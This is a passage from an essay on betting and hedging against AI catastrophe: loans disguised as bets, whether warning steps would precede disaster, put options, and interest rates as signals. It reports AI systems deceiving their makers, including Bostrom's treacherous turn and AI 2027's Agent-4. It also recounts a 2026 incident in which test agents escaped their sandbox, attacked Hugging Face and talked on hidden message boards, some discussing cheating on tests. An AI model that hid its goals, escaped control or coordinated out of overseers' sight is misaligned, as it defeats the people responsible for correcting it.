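The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's 2017 post, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the bet was fine as a way for two prominent people to go on record, but that without the public debate it was just a loan. A participant in *Betting on bad futures*, an online discussion of Jones's idea, concluded more generally that you bet on the world ending soon by taking out loans and against it by making them.

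A pessimist with a choice of lenders should pick the cheapest. Zach Stein-Perlman told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet even if his beliefs were right, because he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 in four years. That loan would have cost roughly 11% a year, while the bet cost 21% a year on top of inflation. Grilo answered that a pessimist should do both, borrowing from banks until the next loan costs as much as the bet and then taking the bet as well. Caplan agrees that sincere pessimists would borrow heavily.

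Colbourn said banks would not lend to him because he has no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency, but at about 10%, and that rate was not guaranteed. He also wanted people to see him stake money on his view, and a private loan would not let him do that.

For someone in his position, the interest rate in the formula should be the rate he pays to borrow, not 2%. If he is already borrowing at 10% above inflation, taking the optimist's money saves him that interest, so r is 10% and the break-even probability for the 2026 bet falls from 46% to 29%. At that rate, the 2017 bet is a bargain whatever he thinks about AI. Even at 6% above inflation, a $100 loan taken out in January 2017 would grow to $213 by 2030, which is more than Yudkowsky will owe. Anyone who couldn't have borrowed more cheaply than that should have taken Caplan's offer, even if they were sure of survival.

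Yudkowsky had run into this problem years earlier, when he suggested a market in which people who expected an early apocalypse would receive an ounce of gold a year from people who expected a late one, and would pay back double once their date had passed. Robin Hanson replied that the prices would just reflect interest rates, because nobody could separate a belief about the apocalypse from an ordinary wish to have money sooner. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruined the idea.

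Longer odds make the loan part of the bet less important. Another reader of Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. Leaving out interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain only if he thinks the chance of that is below 1%. If he earned 5% a year on the $10 for twenty years, the threshold would rise to only 2.7%, so wanting the money early couldn't by itself explain why someone agreed to these terms. A person who thinks unaligned superintelligence is likely to arrive, and who accepts this bet for the money, must think that humanity would almost certainly not survive it.

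### Impatience, wealth and larger stakes

People want money early for many reasons besides fear of AI, such as illness, debt, or trouble saving. In the formula, each of these acts like a higher interest rate, so the bet becomes attractive at a lower probability of extinction. Fox makes the same point about retirement. A 20-year-old who expects the economy to end in 2040 has no reason to save, but most people who don't save just fail to plan ahead, so you can infer little about their expectations from their lack of savings. The clauses about heirs rule out only the simplest case, in which an old person without dependants takes the money and expects to die of other causes before repayment is due.

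Wealth has a similar effect. Colbourn told the commenters that he hoped to more than double his capital if humanity survives, since one successful start-up investment or another rise in cryptocurrency would be enough. If he is right, he can invest €10,000, repay €20,000 and still come out ahead without an extinction. He also put the chance that he would never have to repay at roughly 50%, close to his break-even of 46%. So by his own estimate the Grilo bet was nearly fair, and he could have accepted or refused it without contradicting himself.

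The bettors may also care about something other than the money. Yudkowsky said that his 2017 bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan kept winning his, so Yudkowsky joked that he would save the world by betting Caplan that it would end. One commenter on the Grilo bet thought it slightly bad to make bets that lose money on average for publicity and present them as statements of belief, because that makes other people's bets harder to interpret. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, but agreed that publicity was a major motive.

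The obvious remedy is to raise the stakes. Another reader of Caplan's post complained that nobody's finances depend on $100. A few hundred dollars is also a low price for attention. Colbourn agreed that a bet had to be for a significant amount to have any effect. He offered to bet up to $250,000 and said that in the worst case he would sell a house he rents out.

A stake of that size would give much better evidence of what Colbourn believes, but would also make default much more serious. On the usual terms he would owe half a million dollars, adjusted for inflation. By spring 2024 his public offer had been open for nearly a year and had attracted one person, for about $30. After Grilo's post several more came forward, one willing to bet a six-figure sum. Colbourn was already discussing bets of around €10,000 with a couple of others, but he reported that they were stuck on how to guarantee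 his repayment. Two years later Caplan bet with him for $250, a thousandth of what Colbourn had offered.

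## Whether AI catastrophes would show warning steps

Advance-payment bets are hard to arrange because the optimist has to trust the pessimist for years. If something went visibly wrong before the worst happened, the optimist could pay then, while the pessimist could still spend the money, and neither would have to lend to the other. Cowen's challenge to buy options also depends on such a warning step. But a bettor would collect after a warning step only if several things happened in a row.

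### Five conditions

1. A step occurs. Something happens on the way to the catastrophe, such as an accident, a leak or a failed attempt.
2. People see it, including people outside the company where it happened.
3. They agree on what it means.
4. It comes early enough to settle a bet and use the money.
5. Prices or judges respond. Investors sell, or the person who decides the bet declares a winner.

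If each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would then put the chance of a catastrophe with a usable warning at only about 3%.

A slow disaster might produce several steps, though, and the pessimist needs a bet on only one of them to pay out. With three independent steps, the chance that at least one bet pays out is 70%. Real steps are probably not independent, since an AI system that could hide one could probably hide the others.

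Some bets depend more than others on people agreeing that a warning step has happened. Someone who holds put options needs many investors to become alarmed at about the same time. Two people with a written contract only have to agree beforehand on what counts as a warning step and who decides, but unlike the option holder, they have to guess what that step will look like.

### Small failures first

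Robin Hanson made the case for warning steps in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019). He said that most things that go wrong do so often and on a small scale. Each car crash, for example, kills a few people in one place, so people could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them. He was "mostly skeptical" that AI would bring dangers that people have to tackle before they see "concrete signatures of the problems". He allowed that such dangers exist, and thought the big question was what share of AI's problems would be of this kind.

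Hanson's reason is that technology usually improves in small steps. The best locomotives got faster and more efficient from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He calls this a lack of lumpiness, and it affects forecasts of timing. Suppose people expect human-level AI in 200 years on average. If it will arrive all at once at a random time, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it will come through thousands of small improvements, it will probably take between 180 and 220 years, and the chance for next year is almost zero.

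Hanson thought then that human-level AI was at least a century away. Wennerberg (2026) writes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in November 2026 that an AI system would match the researchers at an AI company sometime in 2027. Hanson's argument about steps could hold even if his dates are wrong, because progress can be quick and still come in small steps.

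Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who takes the danger much more seriously than Hanson does, also expects people to see the effects of weaker systems first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that before any AI could overpower humanity with exotic technology, other AI systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have sped up research enormously. He also doubts that AI systems could keep their abilities secret, because developers train them to do impressive things and this weeds out systems that hold back. So he expects that by the time an AI system could design molecular machines, people would have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

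That is a good argument about abilities but a weaker one about intentions, because a system could show all its abilities in training without revealing what it would do if nobody could stop it.

Other people expect some AI systems to reveal their intentions by acting too early. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a system that expects its developers to change its goals before it is strong enough to take over. It might make a clumsy attempt early, because it would no longer want to take over once its goals had changed. AI systems are also very good at some things and bad at others, so one might be an excellent hacker and still misjudge its chances of success.

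The AI researcher Oren Etzioni compared warning signs to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post listing objections to his argument, points out that the signs help only if they appear well before human-level AI arrives.

### Takeoff speed

How much time there would be for warning steps depends on the speed of the takeoff, the change from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

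Christiano proposed a test that uses economic figures instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. If the United States grew that fast before 2034, MacAskill's side would win the growth bet. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists, and that he expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world by then. But he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

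Warnings from economic figures can also come late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily but have little effect on the economy until it was nearly able to transform it. Suppose the AI industry produces a thousandth of world output and triples its production every year, while everything else grows at 3%. World growth would still be below 5% in the third year, but the world economy would more than double in the eighth.

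Tom Davidson, who models takeoff speeds, predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. A bet that paid out at the 20% mark would give the pessimist three or four years to use the money, about as long as Colbourn has under his bet with Caplan.

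Someone who expects a catastrophe sooner has less time to settle a bet on it. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year AI systems with the wrong goals would stop people from living normally. That covers death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as the release of biological weapons or the start of a major war. A biological weapons release or a major war could itself be a warning step, but it might leave the winner little time to spend the winnings.

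### Smoke without an alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for a clear signal. He allowed that there would be signs but said people would not agree about them.

Yudkowsky starts with an experiment Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of the eight groups, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than an alarm, but everyone hears the alarm and knows it's now acceptable to leave.

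Yudkowsky argues that the warning signs for AI will always be ambiguous. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought, and someone will be able to say the same about the next achievement. Even the people doing the work can badly misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw one three years later.

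Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose a test of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, on which programs then scored 50% to 60%, and said that none would reach 80% to 90% in that time. Within months, one had reached about 70%, so the prediction still held but looked less safe. Anyone writing a bet on a future warning step has to make a similar judgment about what AI will not be able to do by a given date.

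A reader of the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. People trained to react to a chosen advance in AI might do so even if its meaning was unclear. A written bet works a little like a fire drill. Two people decide beforehand what counts as the alarm, and one pays the other when it goes off, even if everyone else thinks it's a false alarm.

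Hanson worries about agreement for a different reason. He says people have been announcing for at least seventy years that the robots are coming, and that each false alarm makes the public less likely to believe a true one.

Bostrom's argument is more troubling for bettors, because it implies that there may be no warning signs. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he describes a "treacherous turn". Suppose developers keep an AI system in a closed environment and will release it only if it behaves well. A system that shares their goals will behave well, but so will a system with other goals if it understands that good behaviour will get it released. The second system will change its behaviour only when nobody can stop it, so good behaviour before then is no evidence that a system is safe.

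The incidents people see will come from systems too simple to hide anything. As AI improves, incidents may become rarer, and people may conclude that smarter AI is safer. An optimist who bet on a low number of incidents would be winning until an AI that had hidden its intentions acted on them.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that alarming events may happen but doubt that they will be clear. They think a superintelligence that was going to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People would then learn lessons about weak AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might respond that the world urgently needed a better AI to defend against pandemics.

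They see Covid as an example of a wasted warning. Experts couldn't rule out that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic, but governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also thought, in August 2025, that the world had responded with "a collective shrug" to earlier signs of trouble, such as AI systems that lied in tests.

These are mainly arguments that warnings won't prevent a catastrophe, but a bettor only needs a warning event that settles the bet beforehand. If a contract names a biological attack made with the help of AI, the pessimist collects when it happens, whatever lesson governments draw. Disagreement about what an event means is a serious problem for someone who holds options, but a much smaller one for someone with a carefully written contract. Both would lose if the first visible event were the catastrophe itself.

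Christiano's view of warning steps is closer to Yudkowsky's than their long disagreement suggests. He sees a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems permanently take power with little opportunity for resistance, and he doesn't expect a strong consensus that AI is dangerous until it already is. He also thinks AI might go from only doing research to controlling everything in less than a year.

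### Four kinds of catastrophe

Some kinds of catastrophe give a bettor a much better chance of being paid in time than others.

| Scenario | Does a step occur? | Do people see it? | Do they agree on what it means? | Is there time to use the money? | Do prices or judges respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden covert takeover | Perhaps, if a weaker system fails first | Only if an attempt fails or someone leaks it | Probably not; it looks like a fault | Possibly only hours | Prices probably don't; a judge can if the contract names the event |
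| Gradual loss of human control | Yes, many small ones | Yes | No; each looks like ordinary business | Yes, years | Prices may rise; a judge needs a measurable threshold |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, if people fall ill soon after infection | Within weeks | On the disease, yes; on AI's part in it, perhaps never | Weeks or months | Prices fall; a judge may be unable to decide the cause |
| Cascading cyberattacks | Yes, smaller attacks | Often, though sometimes months later | On the damage, yes; on what comes next, no | Probably, unless banks fail early | Some prices move; a judge can count attacks |

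In a gradual loss of control, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems to save money or compete. Bettors would have plenty of time to settle a bet, but no obvious date for doing so. They would have to choose a threshold, such as the share of large companies run by AI, and the optimist could reasonably call crossing it progress.

The cause of a pandemic can be hard to establish even when the pandemic itself is obvious. Researchers still argue about where Covid came from, and a bet on an AI-designed virus would also require deciding how much the AI helped. The bettors could avoid that second question by betting on any engineered pandemic, but the bet would then cover pandemics that AI had no part in. Cyberattacks leave better records, but they could shut down the banks needed to pay the winner.

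*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, combines several of these dangers. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research, and each generation is harder to supervise than the last. One system, Agent-4, appears to comply with its makers but has goals opposed to theirs. It quietly undermines their oversight and prepares to shape the design of its successor. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks evidence of this to the press. The leak alarms the public, and the government joins OpenBrain in overseeing the company's work.

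The story then splits into two endings. In the worse one, the work continues and the economy booms. In 2030 the AI releases biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people are "dead within hours", according to a passage Wennerberg quotes.

In that ending, the first four conditions hold only in part. A step occurs, people see it, and more than two years remain, but the people in charge disagree about what to do. A bet payable on a credible report that a leading company's AI was deceiving its makers would have paid in 2027, while one payable on mass deaths would have paid nobody. Put options would probably have expired worthless during the boom. The pessimist's payout therefore depends on a single leak and on a contract that names that kind of event.

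In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted in *AI 2027*. It also lowered the probability it gave to a very fast takeoff, because software improvements take effect only after further training.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Some of its AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed test environment onto the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to get information to help them with the test. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. It made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models had carried it out, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth,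 2026).

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later had access to limited OpenAI records for six days. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that the two organisations found about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board, although the agents were not supposed to communicate. They posted more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

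Soares called the AI models' breakout a warning shot "to not make them smarter" in KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS that it was clear evidence that the world doesn't know how to build such systems safely. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot", according to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine.

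John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was calmer. He told KSAT that people have been creating cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that help AI attack systems also help it defend them. He noted that the disclosure suited a company that needed to raise money. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security firm ESET, also wondered whether marketing was a motive, according to RMF24's *AI wyrwała się z klatki. Doszło do „bezprecedensowego” ataku*. In October, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that observers had panicked because they accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products were.

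Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, drew a third lesson. Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* cites a BBC interview in which Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, called the incident a wake-up call for companies to strengthen their security. Hugging Face also said that defending a platform now requires AI. This is close to the reaction Yudkowsky and Soares feared, in which a disaster caused by AI becomes a reason to use more of it.

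So people saw a step occur but disagreed about what it meant. Even a written bet might have been hard to settle. Suppose two people had bet in 2025 on whether an AI would escape its developer's control and attack another organisation. The pessimist would have asked for the money in July. The optimist could have replied, as Higgins did, that the agents had never been properly restricted, or that OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the test. The judge would have needed terms that covered both objections.

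The attack came to light within days because the victim noticed it and said so. Other incidents came out only later. CBS News reported in September that, in the days after the attack became public, Anthropic and Meta had revealed that their models had also reached outside networks during internal tests. Researchers had also just found another message board, on an obscure German wiki, that OpenAI's agents had been using since May. It held about 18,000 messages, some of which discussed how to cheat on tests.

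OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own internal networks, but METR and Redwood couldn't assess that attack because it fell outside the period their records covered. A delay of three or four months would do little harm to a bettor in a takeoff as slow as Davidson's. But if the dangerous period lasted only a few months, the news might come too late to help.

The companies responded to the incidents. OpenAI briefed the White House, according to KSAT, and promised to work with Hugging Face to investigate the attack and strengthen defences. Hugging Face patched the weaknesses that the agents had used and rebuilt the systems they had attacked, RMF24 reported. Anthropic brought in METR researchers to help understand what had gone wrong in its own tests, according to CBS News.

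The response was more than general indifference, but much less than Soares had asked for. CBS noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models less than two months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

A stronger response can also make a warning harder to interpret. If a company stops training after an alarming incident and no catastrophe follows, the pessimist can say the warning worked, and the optimist can say there was never any danger. A bet on the incident would still pay the pessimist, but it would not settle who was right about the danger.

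## Options and other market positions that pay before the worst

Anyone who wants to bet privately on a warning step has to find an optimist to take the other side and a judge whom both people trust. A buyer of put options needs neither, because the exchange supplies a seller and the level of the stock index decides the result. Tyler Cowen has been urging AI pessimists to buy them since at least 2024. The argument he published on Marginal Revolution in August 2026 comes down to four claims:

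1. Many bad AI scenarios, and perhaps almost all of them, include earlier points of great worry and damage.
2. Share prices fall at those points.
3. People who own puts can cash them in then, well before everyone dies.
4. Spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts is enough. The buyer doesn't need to borrow and can keep the rest of their savings in shares.

Most later debate has been about the first claim. The second is at least as doubtful, because AI that frightens people may also be very profitable.

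Cowen's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) had already listed ten excuses he had heard from effective altruists for not betting against the market. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning, and many of them worry about AI. Some saw no reason to gamble, didn't know how to make such a bet, owned no shares anyway, or asked what use money would be if the world was ending. Others had made a lot of money from Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and expected to make more. Others said that the end might come suddenly because an AI would have reason to deceive us, that nobody knows the date, that the stock market didn't predict Hitler, or that things will be great if the world doesn't end.

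Cowen left most of these for readers to answer and suggested asking a chatbot for help. He did answer the one about gambling, saying that for people with these beliefs it would be hedging. He also told commenters that his case requires only that prices fall at some point once people recognise that the end of the world might be coming, not that markets are always right.

### What a put costs and what it pays

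Suppose a stock index stands at 100. A put with a strike of 70 gives its owner the right to sell the index for 70 in a year's time. The put costs 1. If the index ends the year above 70, the put expires worthless and the buyer has lost 1. If the index ends at 50, the put pays 20, the difference between 70 and 50. Cowen recommends puts that are "seriously out of the money", which are cheap because their strike is so far below today's price that they rarely pay.

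If p is the probability that the index falls to 50, and the put otherwise pays nothing, the buyer's average gain is

20p − 1,

which is zero when p is 5%. At this price, $5,000 buys 5,000 puts, and they would pay $100,000 in the crash. Someone who buys them every year breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5% each year, which adds up to about a 40% chance of at least one crash in ten years.

Put prices already reflect the risk of a crash. Suppose a put pays 20 in a crash, and most traders think the chance of one is 2% a year. The average payout would be 0.4, but sellers might still charge 1, because they would have to pay out just when their other investments had lost value. A pessimist who accepts the 2% as the risk from recessions, wars and banking panics would expect to profit only if they thought AI added more than 3 percentage points a year.

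A high p(doom) doesn't easily produce that much. In the example of the five conditions, a 10% chance of catastrophe left about a 3% chance of one with a usable warning. Spread over ten years, that 3% adds 0.3 points a year. The pessimist's total is then 2.3% a year, and each dollar spent on puts returns 46 cents on average. Someone who expects AI to cause several severe crashes without a catastrophe has a much better reason to buy puts.

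Cowen would say that this is how insurance works. He tells pessimists to think of the premiums as a mistaken insurance policy if their fears prove wrong. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the buyer after a crash as before it, the break-even probability falls from 5% to 2.5%, just above the pessimist's 2.3%. A deeper crash would also help. If the index fell to 20, the put would pay 50 and the break-even probability would be 2%.

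Some of Cowen's critics say markets are bad at pricing rare, distant risks. He replies that this is all the more reason to buy puts. He is right that an underpriced put is a good purchase, but the buyer still needs the crash to come before the put expires.

### An index that rises before it falls

Suppose AI first makes companies so profitable that the index triples to 300, and then something frightening halves it to 150. That is still more than twice the strike of 70, so the put is worthless even though its owner correctly predicted the crash and its size.

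In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen thinks that people who expect calamities in the next ten years should buy some puts even if they are unsure when, and that they don't need ten-year options. They can buy a new one-year put every year, with a strike 30% below the index's current level. When the index reaches 300, the new strike is 210, so a fall to 150 pays 60. If puts still cost 1% of the index, that put costs 3 and pays 20 times its price, as before. A person spending $5,000 a year would still collect $100,000, after paying $35,000 in premiums if the index took six years to triple.

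Buying a new put every year doesn't help against a slow decline. If the index falls by 20% a year for three years, it goes from 100 to 80, then 64, then 51. The strikes in those years are 70, 56 and 45, so none of the three puts pays anything if held to the end of its year, although the index has lost almost half its value.

After a scare, traders may charge 2 for the put that used to cost 1, which raises the break-even probability to 10%. People who wait for the first alarming incident before buying will therefore pay more. People who already own puts can sell them at the higher price immediately, even if the index never reaches the strike.

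Cowen suggested in Marginal Revolution (2024) that one could "go long volatility" and send the profits to Somalia for the few years that remained. This means buying contracts that gain when prices swing widely in either direction. An investor could buy the put at 70 together with a call, a contract that gives the right to buy the index at a fixed price, with a strike of 130. Someone who expects a boom followed by a disaster could still miss the gains from the boom, because an index that grew by 20% a year would roughly triple in six years without any of the yearly calls paying.

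Short sellers risk more than buyers of puts. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so their losses have no limit if the price keeps rising. Mark Spiegel, a hedge-fund manager, shorted Nvidia because he expected its chip sales to slow, then gave up after a small loss, according to Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* (February 2026). Most ways of betting against the market can wipe out an investor who is right too early, according to Strange Loop Canon. The buyer of a put can lose only the premium, but may have to pay it repeatedly for many years.

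### Replies to the challenge

Cowen opened his August post by quoting a reply from Tom Chivers, a science writer. Chivers' median expectation is that AI boosts the economy enormously, so he thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea. He also sees a small but real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

Cowen answered that Chivers could buy a few puts and keep the rest of his money in shares. This answers the first half of Chivers's reply well, because spending 1% of a portfolio on puts each year gives up little of the gain from a boom. The second half is harder to answer. Cowen says Chivers leaves out scenarios in which a visible disaster comes before the final one, and how much this matters depends on how likely those scenarios are.

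Yglesias says that some prominent people in AI safety advise buying large amounts of out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay only if the market rises fast. He divides their view into two claims, that AI will become transformative at an accelerating pace and that this has a real chance of causing extinction. The second claim is why they want new policies, but the first matters more to an investor, whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 85%. For an investor, the opposite of the safety position is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" that the safety position is so hard to tell apart from AI optimism.

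Cowen had already heard this argument, since two of the ten excuses he listed were about Nvidia. In August he added that holding shares is an easy bet, because someone can be totally wrong about the world and still earn a normal return. That is a fair reason not to treat a profit on Nvidia as evidence that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't show that someone who expects a boom should own fewer shares.

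Liron Shapira puts the chance of doom at 50% and still recommends shares. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, Shapira (2026) describes an "Icarus curve", on which AI is the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops listening to humans. If he is right, share prices will peak shortly before the catastrophe, and a put option bought while they are rising will expire worthless.

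Someone on Twitter objected more directly that AI systems would already control all infrastructure by the time any humans started to worry about a takeover. Cowen replied that the objector was already worried. He found it strange that someone who saw the danger coming would think nobody else would notice as the problems multiplied. He also asked why the objector held the view so strongly now if future evidence wouldn't persuade anyone.

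Bostrom's treacherous turn is one answer to this. Pessimists who expect an AI system to hide its goals rely on an argument that people can already assess, and they don't expect later evidence to add much. Cowen says their position isn't contradictory in the narrow sense, though he finds it absurd. His prediction that worry will spread is better supported, since worry spread widely after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. But Cowen's bet also depends on the worried people selling shares.

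Cowen also argues that if the end does come suddenly, a pessimist who paid for the puts out of savings would die without ever having consumed less. He is right about people who would otherwise have left the money in an account until the end, but the argument doesn't apply to someone who would have given it to a campaign to prevent the disaster.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected that pessimists may not know which shares to bet against. Cowen replied that if it matters which shares you choose, the risk isn't systemic. A put on a whole index avoids that choice, but it pays only if the disaster drags down the index. If AI-enabled hacking ruined hundreds of small firms while the largest technology companies sold better defences, an index dominated by those companies could rise.

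The Economist's September column on the dispute, which the Hindustan Times republished, argues that the call for accountability is understandable but that bets on the dangers of advanced AI can be hard to place. It calls the most extreme dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable". That is true of a contract on extinction but much less so of Cowen's puts, because the exchange only has to survive a market crash for them to pay.

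### What worried investors would do with their shares

Suppose Cowen is right and the pessimists win the argument, so that millions of investors think there is a real chance of extinction. They might sell their shares, but they would have to put the money somewhere, and bonds and bank deposits would also be worthless after an extinction.

*The end times portfolio is long*, a 2024 Model Thinking article excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), models people who divide their savings among a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky share in something else. A higher chance of doom makes them spend more now and save less, but it doesn't change how they divide their savings, so in the model a high p(doom) is no reason to short the market. However, the model assumes that the average return and riskiness of shares stay the same, while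 Cowen argues that they will change because a crash will come before the catastrophe.

Even without a crash, shares would lose some value if everyone saved less. In the simplest valuation, the price of a share divided by next year's earnings is about

1 / (r + x − g),

where r is the yearly return that investors want from shares, x is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of earnings. With r at 8%, g at 3% and no extinction risk, the ratio is 20. If investors came to believe in a 5% yearly chance of extinction and nothing else changed, it would fall to 10. An index at 100 would drop to 50, and the put with a strike of 70 would pay 20. This would happen without an accident or any damage, simply because investors had changed their minds.

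However, few people think the yearly chance is 5%. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. If every investor adopted it, the ratio would fall from 20 to about 17 and the index from 100 to 83. The put with a strike of 70 would expire worthless if the index stayed at 83, though someone who sold it soon after the fall would probably make a profit.

Expected growth can offset even the larger effect. If investors believe in a 5% yearly chance of extinction but also expect earnings to grow at 8% a year instead of 3%, the ratio is 20 again. Shapira argued similarly in October that a valuation based on his own beliefs gives 20 times next year's earnings, the price of the S&P 500 at the time. Cowen wrote in 2024 that market prices offer "zero support" for the pessimists' predictions. If Shapira's calculation is right, stock prices don't count against those predictions either,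 because a safe future with slow growth and a dangerous one with fast growth can produce the same price.

### Real interest rates as a test

Bonds might be able to tell those two futures apart. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that real interest rates would be high if investors expected powerful AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save, and the same is true of people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more interest to persuade anyone to lend. The simplest version of the theory behind this is

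real rate = impatience + x + θg,

where g is now the growth of what people consume and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as they get richer. The table takes impatience as 1% and θ as 1, and uses the same growth rate for earnings and consumption.

| What investors expect | Growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Share price divided by earnings | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
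| An ordinary future | 3% | 0% | 20 | 4% |
| A risk the size of Hubinger's | 3% | 1% | 17 | 5% |
| A high risk without a boom | 3% | 5% | 10 | 9% |
| A high risk with a boom | 8% | 5% | 20 | 14% |

The first and last rows have the same share price, but interest rates differ by ten percentage points. In the last row, investors would also have reason to sell shares priced at 20 times earnings, because the shares would return about 13% a year (5% in earnings and 8% in growth) for as long as humanity lasted, while safe bonds returned 14%. Shapira seems to see the difficulty, since the part of his October episode on this subject is headed "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

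Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their post. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. A pessimist who thinks investors are underestimating it can short long-term bonds. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by 44%. The trade pays whether investors start to expect a boom, a disaster or both. That would suit the people Yglesias describes, but a profit would not show which outcome they had been right about. Investors also have to change their minds before the short seller runs out of money.

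There are several objections to the theory behind the test. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms, and that people's reasons to save may depend on what AI produces. If AI makes today's goods cheap, people will have plenty later and want to borrow now. If it produces treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save up for them, which would push interest rates down.

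The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite results with different assumptions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumes that the wealthiest people will control the most AI labour, so everyone competes to become wealthy before the AI arrives. Savings rates become extremely high and interest rates rise, but nobody gains a larger share of the AI labour because everyone else has saved too.

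*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents a newer model in which people differ from one another and face more risk. Growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca finds a small negative effect on yields for bonds of every length, and he advises caution in reading yields as a sign of what investors expect from AI. In this model, long-term rates could be low even if the market expects AI to transform the economy.

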